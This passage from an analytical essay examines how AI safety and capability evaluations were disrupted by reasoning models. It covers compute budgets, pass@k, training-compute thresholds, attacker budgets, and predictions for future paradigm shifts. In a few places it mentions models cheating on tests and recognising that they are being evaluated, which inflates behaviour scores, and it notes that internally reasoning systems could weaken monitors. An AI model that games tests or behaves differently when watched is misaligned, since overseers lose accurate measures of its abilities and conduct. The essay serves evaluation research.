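That may have been harmless. But extra parallel answers had helped o1 much more in mathematics than in science, so evaluators need to measure the effect for each kind of task. Measuring it on a sample of the safety tests would have taken little effort relative to the risk of releasing the product on an assumption. An outside evaluator can also approximate a pro mode by sampling the ordinary model several times and having a model pick the best answer.

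The gap resembles the one created by o1's earlier checkpoint, except that here the weights are the same and the compute differs.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, has made developers put more of this in writing. Companies that follow the Code publish a summary of how they assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's summary, and it is also the safety framework that California law requires. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, is much lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

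In that document OpenAI again calls a one-time test a lower bound and promises safety margins. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It does not explain how large a margin to add for compute that the test did not use. The formula above suggests one way to set the margin, as a multiple of the budget instead of a number of points.

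OpenAI also writes there that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability, although passing them does not prove that the model has it. This makes sense for an easy test. A model that cannot exploit a simple flaw is unlikely to break into a well-defended system, but a model that can may still fail at the harder task. However, failing the easy test helps rule out the harder ability only if the model failed for lack of ability, so a test that ended at a small token limit cannot rule out much.

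GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it could not implement them in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has sections on regular Risk Reports and on outside review of them, including when reviewers get access. Those reports would be a natural place to publish the compute used for each result.

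OpenAI has a similar opportunity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws avoid the difficulty of testing models by using the amount of computation that went into training them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. As *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* explains, the EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's law uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

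Training compute is useful to regulators because a company knows it before the model exists, and because it does not depend on prompts, scaffolds or whether the model performs at its full ability in tests. But it works as a proxy for ability only while more training compute reliably produces a more capable model, and reasoning models weaken that link.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, raises the objection that a developer could stay below such a limit and make up the difference with inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests this objection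 by examining how much a developer could gain this way. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla carried out the study as a project for a MIRI fellowship, and it does not represent MIRI's official view.

He combined public benchmark results with estimates of training compute, sorted models into bands by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He then asked how many tokens each training-compute band needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. From this he concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude).

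The two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. The 1.4 may have come from reading 14 as 1.4 × 10. The corrected value still fits an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude by Villalobos and Atkinson, which the post cites.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. A common rule for training splits extra compute evenly between a larger model and more text, so a model trained with ten times the compute is about three times as large and uses about three times as much compute per token. If so, the smaller model would need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger one, and evading a limit would take less compute than the token counts suggest.

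The estimate rests on a single benchmark score. The token counts appear to be totals for all 198 questions in the test, or roughly 560 and 8,100 tokens per question, far fewer than the millions an agent uses on a hacking task. Developers have not disclosed the training compute of most closed models, and the bands mix models of different ages and designs. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, which is how a pro mode or a patient attacker would use extra compute.

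He found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every period he examined, and argues that this limits how far inference can replace training. Ord worried that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might come to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Even if the exchange rate held over that whole range, closing that gap would take about 16,000 times as many inference tokens at Ruiloba Portilla's rate, or 3,000 times as many at the corrected rate.

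However, the plateaus come from short-answer tests, such as science and mathematics questions. AISI found much later plateaus, or none, when agents worked on long tasks. A regulator worried about hacking should give more weight to the long-task results.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the exchange rate depends on the task. Training gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute as training gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as many points as gpt-oss-20b from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

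Training compute thresholds remain useful for deciding which developers need scrutiny, but they are much less useful for ruling out danger from models below the threshold. Because inference is paid for on every use, running a weaker model with a large inference budget may be cheap enough for a single attack, even though it would be an expensive way to serve millions of customers.

### Whose budget matters

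Evaluators still need to limit how much they spend on a test. On any task where a computer can check the answer, a weak model with an unlimited budget eventually succeeds. Brown gives the example of sudoku, which a program can solve by trying random numbers until they fit. Without a limit, every model would cross some thresholds, and the test would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

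In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown calls for frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* similarly describes economically rational adversaries, who stop when inference costs more than the attack is worth or more than another way of carrying it out.

That second comparison can make a $10 million capability less alarming. At $120 an hour, the same money pays for about 83,000 hours of skilled human work, or about 40 years of one person's full-time work. A state can also already hire hackers. OpenAI applies a similar test, tracking an ability only if older tools did not already let the same actor cause the harm at the same scale and cost. But the comparison understates the danger where experts are scarce, where hiring them would expose the plan, or where a model can finish in a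 week what would take a team years.

OpenAI's definitions already suggest different budgets for different thresholds. The High threshold in biology concerns help for "novice" actors with basic technical training, so a test should reflect what one person could pay. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle tier for hacking concerns small organisations. The definition of the Critical threshold in hacking does not specify an attacker, but it covers attacks on military and industrial systems. A state's budget is therefore a reasonable choice, and Brown's $10 million applies to this threshold.

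Setting the attacker's budget too high also has a downside, because it can lead to unnecessary safeguards that use substantial resources. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute. A mistaken all-clear could do far more damage, so an evaluator who is unsure of the attacker's budget should lean towards the larger estimate.

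Scher, who has studied how fast inference prices fall, points out that elicitation involves much more than inference compute, and that developers replace models too quickly for anyone to spend long getting the best performance out of one. An attacker with $1,000 and a good scaffold may do better than an evaluator with $10,000 and a poor one.

The right budget also changes over time. Brown's slides suggest that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a drop by a factor of 10,000. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates vary widely with the method, but his median is a much smaller drop. It puts the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score on a broad index of benchmarks at a factor of 73, which would bring $1 million down to about $13,700.

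Most of that fall in cost comes from newer models that do the same work for less money, so it should count differently in the decision about the model under test. The relevant budget for that decision is what an attacker could spend on this model while it is available. A model with published weights stays available indefinitely because nobody can recall it. The expensive test can also serve as a forecast. If a model can carry out a serious attack for $1 million this year, defenders have some warning before a cheaper successor lets criminals afford the same attack.

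## What the cases share and what they predict about larger changes

Reasoning models disrupted established test methods in at least nine ways between late 2024 and 2026. In the table, C marks a part of a test that carried over unchanged, A marks a part that gave valid results again after someone adjusted a setting, and R marks a part that evaluators had to replace or still need to replace. The delay is the time from the first affected model or result to the first public account of the fault.

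| Case | Tasks | Prompt and scaffold | Compute budget | Sampling | Scoring | Conclusion | Direction of error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tests of o1 | C | A | A | C | C | A | Too low | None |
| ARC Prize and o3 | C | A | A | A | C | A | Both | None for cost |
| Pass@k | C | C | A | R | R | A | Both | 7 months |
| Test scripts | C | A | A | C | A | A | Mostly too low | Days to 2 years |
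| Long hacking runs | C | R | A | C | C | A | Too low | 4 to 11 months |
| Curves on seven benchmarks | C | R | A | A | C | A | Mostly too low | 13 months |
| Time horizons | A | C | A | A | C | A | Too low | 3 to 5 months |
| Cheating and test awareness | A | C | C | C | R | R | Mostly too high | Up to 5 months |
| Safety thresholds | C | C | A | A | C | R | Too low | About a year, no repair yet |

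Tasks needed the least change. Evaluators could keep them as they were in seven cases, and in the other two they added tasks or repaired flawed ones. The compute budget needed a new setting in eight cases. Every conclusion had to change, but seven became valid again with a condition attached, usually the compute budget used to get the score. The other two, the time horizon of a model that cheats and the preset danger score, need to be replaced by a different kind of claim.

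Some of these marks are arguable. Compaction counts as a replacement in the long hacking runs because the older scaffolds had no such option, but as an adjustment for ARC Prize because OpenAI offered it as a setting by July 2026. Counting it as an adjustment throughout would reduce the number of replacements among the 54 marks from seven to five, with none in the scaffold.

A task that carries over to a new kind of model keeps its existing faults. Berriche and colleagues looked at 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker examined 998 of them and judged the official answer wrong in 238. These errors are unrelated to reasoning models and will continue to affect tests of new kinds of model until someone corrects the answers.

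People wrote about these nine cases because something had gone wrong, so the table doesn't show how often tests fail in general. The cases are also not fully independent, since AISI was involved in four of them.

Capability scores were mostly too low, because a capable model can fail a badly fitted test in many ways, while a weak model has few ways to pass it. Scores were too high only when a model could pass without the ability, such as through an exploit or enough repeated guesses. A model that recognises it is being tested can also score too high on tests of good behaviour. Capability scores that are too low and behaviour scores that are too high both make a system seem safer than it is.

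How long a fault takes to find depends on whether it shows up in a single run. Testers saw o1's broken tool calls immediately, but a run with too small a budget still produces a plausible score, and those faults took months to find. Fixing the faults was quicker. ARC Prize published results from a second harness within two months of OpenAI's complaint. AISI was testing models at several budgets by July 2026, four months after its first study of long hacking runs.

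### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting tests to survive other changes goes like this:

1. A behavioural test needs only a system that can attempt a task and an output that someone can score.
2. Any AI system capable enough to matter can attempt tasks and produce such outputs.
3. When reasoning models arrived, the tasks and environments went on working, and evaluators repaired most of the rest by changing settings.
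4. Therefore behavioural tests will survive other changes in how developers build AI, with repairs of a similar size.

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, hold a strong version of this view. Tests for dangerous abilities or scheming, and the software that automates them, treat the system as a black box, so these researchers expect both to run unmodified on AIs that are not language models. They add that once researchers know which question to ask and how to set up the test, they can repeat it on a new system, and coding agents can do much of the work.

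The table also suggests an economic benefit if tasks are the part that lasts, because most of the money evaluators spend on building tests would go into something they can reuse. Tasks are among the most expensive parts of a test to make, since evaluators may have to time skilled people on them or build whole simulated networks. A token limit costs nothing to change, although running at the new limit may cost a lot.

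However, the first two premises show only that someone can run the test. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes observations, such as a system's percentage score on a benchmark, from constructs, which are underlying factors that explain the system's behaviour, such as low arithmetic ability. An evaluator can always get an observation, but decisions about release depend on constructs, so the third premise has to support the whole inference from observation to construct.

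Supporters of transfer concede that a personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently from its training. They hope that any system trained on the same world will develop similar internal concepts, and so generalise in similar ways. Some evidence from neural networks supports this, but reasoning models are a poor test of it because they are developed from ordinary language models.

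### The argument against transfer

The opposing argument starts from the assumptions that evaluators make without noticing. In the nine cases, these included:

- A model gives its answer before its first line break.
- A run that ends without an answer would have failed anyway.
- An agent loses nothing important when the software deletes old messages.
- The budget at which one generation of models stops improving is large enough for the next.
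- A model that passes the check has done the work.
- An attacker will spend about as much as the evaluator did.

Every test depends on assumptions of this sort, and evaluators tend to discover them only when a new system violates one. Until then, the scores look normal. A larger change would violate more of these assumptions, including some that nobody has had reason to consider. On this view, the fact that a test still works after one change is little evidence that it will work after the next, because nobody has tested the assumptions that the first change left intact.

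Some researchers had already written these assumptions down. In 2013, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo treated the time allowance as part of the test. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI warned that they might have underestimated o1's abilities because they spent little on testing. Fifteen months later, the usual budgets were still small, and AISI reported that accurate estimates of hacking ability probably need "significantly larger inference budgets than commonly assumed".

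Evaluators also had evidence to support using small budgets. In its 2024 tests of GPT-4o, METR found that a larger budget improved agents' performance less than people's. That finding was sound for GPT-4o, but applying it to later models caused problems.

New tests can repeat old mistakes too. RedSage-Bench dates from 2026, more than a year after reasoning models went on sale, so old code does not explain its line-break fault.

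The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from robotics. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison between walking controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning and a very simple oscillator that produces a fixed rhythm without using sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, but when researchers added sensor noise, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. The similar benchmark scores of these two very different architectures did not predict how either would behave in new conditions. In another study the paper cites, the same standard algorithms ranked differently on two apparently equivalent versions of a task.

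Cherep and colleagues want evaluators to keep studying behaviour, but to vary the environment and reconstruct an agent's strategy from its actions, as biologists do with animals, instead of recording only whether the agent succeeded.

Alignment researchers have a similar dispute about safety work in general. Some expect progress on the small problems of the current paradigm to be of little use under the next one. Others reply that most productive research in any field consists of small problems, and that nobody can be sure a new paradigm is coming. A simple formula separates the two disagreements. If p is the chance that the current paradigm lasts and s is the share of a piece of work that would carry over to a new one, the expected share of its value that survives is

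p + (1 − p) · s

Suppose the probability of a new paradigm, p, is 50%, and s is the share of its value that a piece of work would keep if one arrived. With invented values for s, writing evaluation tasks (s = 0.8) would keep 90% of its value on average, and tuning a scaffold for one model (s = 0.1) would keep 55%. People who disagree about p should therefore still agree that writing tasks is worthwhile.

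The arguments for and against transfer can both be right, because the first concerns how much work it will take to repair evaluation methods and the second concerns how long evaluators will be wrong before they make the repairs. The argument for transfer is the better guide for investment decisions over the next ten years, but a safety team that has two weeks to decide on a release should give more weight to the argument against it.

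### How much one example can prove

The nine cases all involve the same change in how developers build AI, so they count as one observation. Let q be the chance that such a change leaves a test's tasks usable. If every value of q seemed equally likely beforehand, one survival raises the average estimate from 50% to 67% and leaves a 5% chance that q is below 22%. Nine independent survivals would have raised the average to 91%, with a 5% chance that q is below 74%.

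Even the weaker figure applies to the next change only if that change resembles this one. Tasks transferred less well in an earlier change, from older AI systems to agents. Cherep and colleagues describe the older systems, such as spam filters and image classifiers, as static. They turn one input into one output, and evaluators measure their accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Agents act over many steps, so evaluators had to build environments for them. They can still run the old examples, but they learn little about an agent by doing so.

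Reasoning models were a smaller change. They still read and wrote text tokens. Their weights stayed fixed during a test, evaluators could reset them between attempts, and the same few developers sold access through much the same interface. The models had also learned from human text before reinforcement learning, so they could follow written instructions and recognize exam questions. The table lists assumptions that this change tested barely or not at all.

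| Assumption | A system that would break it | Part of the test at risk first |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed | One that learns after release | Conclusion |
| Attempts are independent | One whose memory the evaluator cannot erase | Sampling |
| Tokens measure the work done | One that reasons in internal states instead of text | Compute budget |
| The system follows written instructions | One that learned to act before it learned language | Prompt and scaffold |
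| The test subject is a single system | A group of agents that share work | Scoring |
| Tasks that take people longer are harder | One whose strengths differ greatly from people's | Tasks |

The first assumption matters because an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid only until the developer's next update, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

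Memory would damage pass@k. The usual formula relies on every attempt having the same chance of success, but for a system that remembers, the chance changes from one attempt to the next:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

Suppose the system solves a task 5% of the time on its first attempt, and its chance of success rises by two percentage points with each further attempt. A user who lets it try ten times will see at least one success 78% of the time. An evaluator who tests ten fresh copies will see one only 40% of the time. The evaluator could copy the user's procedure, but would then need new tasks each time they repeated the measurement.

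Tokens are a good measure of work only if each one takes about the same amount of computation. GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune reported uses looped Transformers, may already strain this assumption. If it does not hold, two models could write the same number of tokens while using very different amounts of computation. If a system did most of its reasoning internally, a capability curve plotted against tokens would be close to meaningless.

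AISI treats the link between human time and difficulty as an open question, and has tested it only in hacking and software engineering. It expects that agents may need fewer tokens for work that takes a human an hour as models improve, or where the work is easier to compress.

### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

How much the episode proves also depends on how big the change was. Chollet made the strongest claim for a big change in ARC Prize's report on the o3 preview, where he called the model a "qualitative shift". In his account, a language model learns millions of small programs from human text and, when prompted, retrieves one and applies it. A bigger model has more programs but still cannot combine them into a new one for an unfamiliar problem. He thought o3 could, and concluded that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 the same results.

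Chollet's evidence was the sudden jump on ARC-AGI-1. But the same report mentions that a brute-force search over simple programs had scored up to 50% years earlier, and that a large group of low-compute contest programs together scored 81% on another hidden set of tasks. A high score therefore doesn't require the ability he had in mind. ARC Prize had no access to o3's workings and did not report what GPT-4o would score with 1,024 samples.

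Chollet also thought that o3 depended on chains of reasoning labelled by human experts, and he considered this a limitation. A month later, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at length without them. This supports his larger claim, because it makes the training look less like imitation.

Yue and colleagues see a much smaller change, because they think the base model already had the ability. Besides the pass@k crossover, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text unsurprising:

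PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

On two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, the base model gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability per token as its own more typical answers. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning was already present in the base model.

An average over the whole answer can hide the steps that matter. If a 1,000-token answer contains five decisive tokens that the base model would each choose only one time in a thousand, those tokens raise the perplexity by only about 3.5%, but the base model would choose all five about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The pass@k results are better evidence because they record which problems the base model actually solved.

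Those results also show how much a single answer per problem understates a model's ability. On the 821 competition problems, each of six training algorithms closed only about a quarter of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256.

Each view gives some reason to doubt that tests will transfer. If Chollet is right, test tasks have already remained usable through a qualitative change in models, which is encouraging. But it would also mean that an ability can appear with no sign of it in older models, so testing those models harder would give no warning. If Yue and colleagues are right, an evaluator can find much of what a later model will do reliably by sampling today's model hundreds of times. But reasoning models would then be a small change that still disrupted the compute budget in eight cases out of nine, so a large change should cause more problems.

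The evidence from short answers supports Yue and colleagues, at least for the small models they could study. Chollet's view fits the long agent runs of 2026 better, since nobody has shown that a base model can match them by making many attempts. Researchers could test both claims in one experiment by giving an open-weight model 1,024 attempts at every ARC-AGI-1 task, both before and after reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses would matter less than on the AIME, because each answer is a whole grid of colours.

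### Predictions that could fail

In these predictions, a "larger change" means a system that a leading developer releases or gives to outside testers and that breaks at least one of the first four assumptions in the table of untested assumptions. The probabilities are rough judgements based on a single episode.

1. **The prompt or scaffold will break first (85%).** Outside testers will have to change it within the first two weeks to get usable results. The prediction fails if an unmodified agent scores within five points of the best result that anyone gets from the same version in the following year.

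2. **The first capability scores will be too low (80%).** When someone retests the same version a year later with a better set-up, more than half of the original scores will rise by more than their margin of error. METR's reviews of failed runs offer an earlier check. METR classed 78 of GPT-4o's 152 failures (51%) as spurious, and about 70% of o1's. A new kind of system should also start above half. If most of its failures come from real limits, the old methods fit better than expected.

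3. **Evaluators will take at least four months to publish a measurement of how far their usual compute budgets fall short (65%).** They have become more alert to this fault, so a system that still counts its work in tokens may give a shorter delay. The budgets themselves have not stopped growing. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than its predecessors. That is ten times the largest budget in AISI's network tests.

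4. **Repairs to settings will take less than four months once someone has published the fault, but replacing a scoring rule or a type of conclusion will take more than a year (70%).** The prediction fails if evaluators agree on a new way to handle cheating or state a safety threshold within that year.

5. **At least 80% of existing command-line, programming and hacking tasks will still give valid results (75%).** This holds only if evaluators can reset the system. If it remembers earlier attempts, tasks should be among the first parts to fail, because every task becomes a practice question after one use.

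6. **The first tests of good behaviour will make the system look better than it is (60%).** Later tests in settings that look less like tests should find more rule-breaking. This is the least certain prediction about direction, because a system with no background in human text might not recognise a test at all.

METR found that the o1 preview did not exceed the best public model in METR's tests, but it would not put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities. Testers of a more unusual system should be at least as cautious, because they will have less reason to set such a limit. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains that when evaluators can no longer show that a system is unable to do harm, developers have to show that their safeguards would prevent it. Evaluators then test the safeguards, which often include a monitor.

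A monitor, however, depends more on the architecture than a hacking task does, because a system that reasons internally would give the monitor less to read. If evaluators replace tests of ability with tests of monitoring, part of the new method may transfer worse than the old one.

The schedule could also be too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that five years passed between the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. With that computing now available, any leading developer willing to bet on a new design could train it at full scale quickly. Reasoning models were fast even by this standard, with only 14 weeks between the release of the early o1 and ARC Prize's results for o3. That is less than the shortest delay in the third prediction.

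Evaluators can check some of this before a larger change arrives, because small research models that reason in internal states or update their weights during a task already exist. Running a standard set of tests on them with the old token limits and scaffolds would show which parts fail, and whether anyone looking only at the scores would notice.
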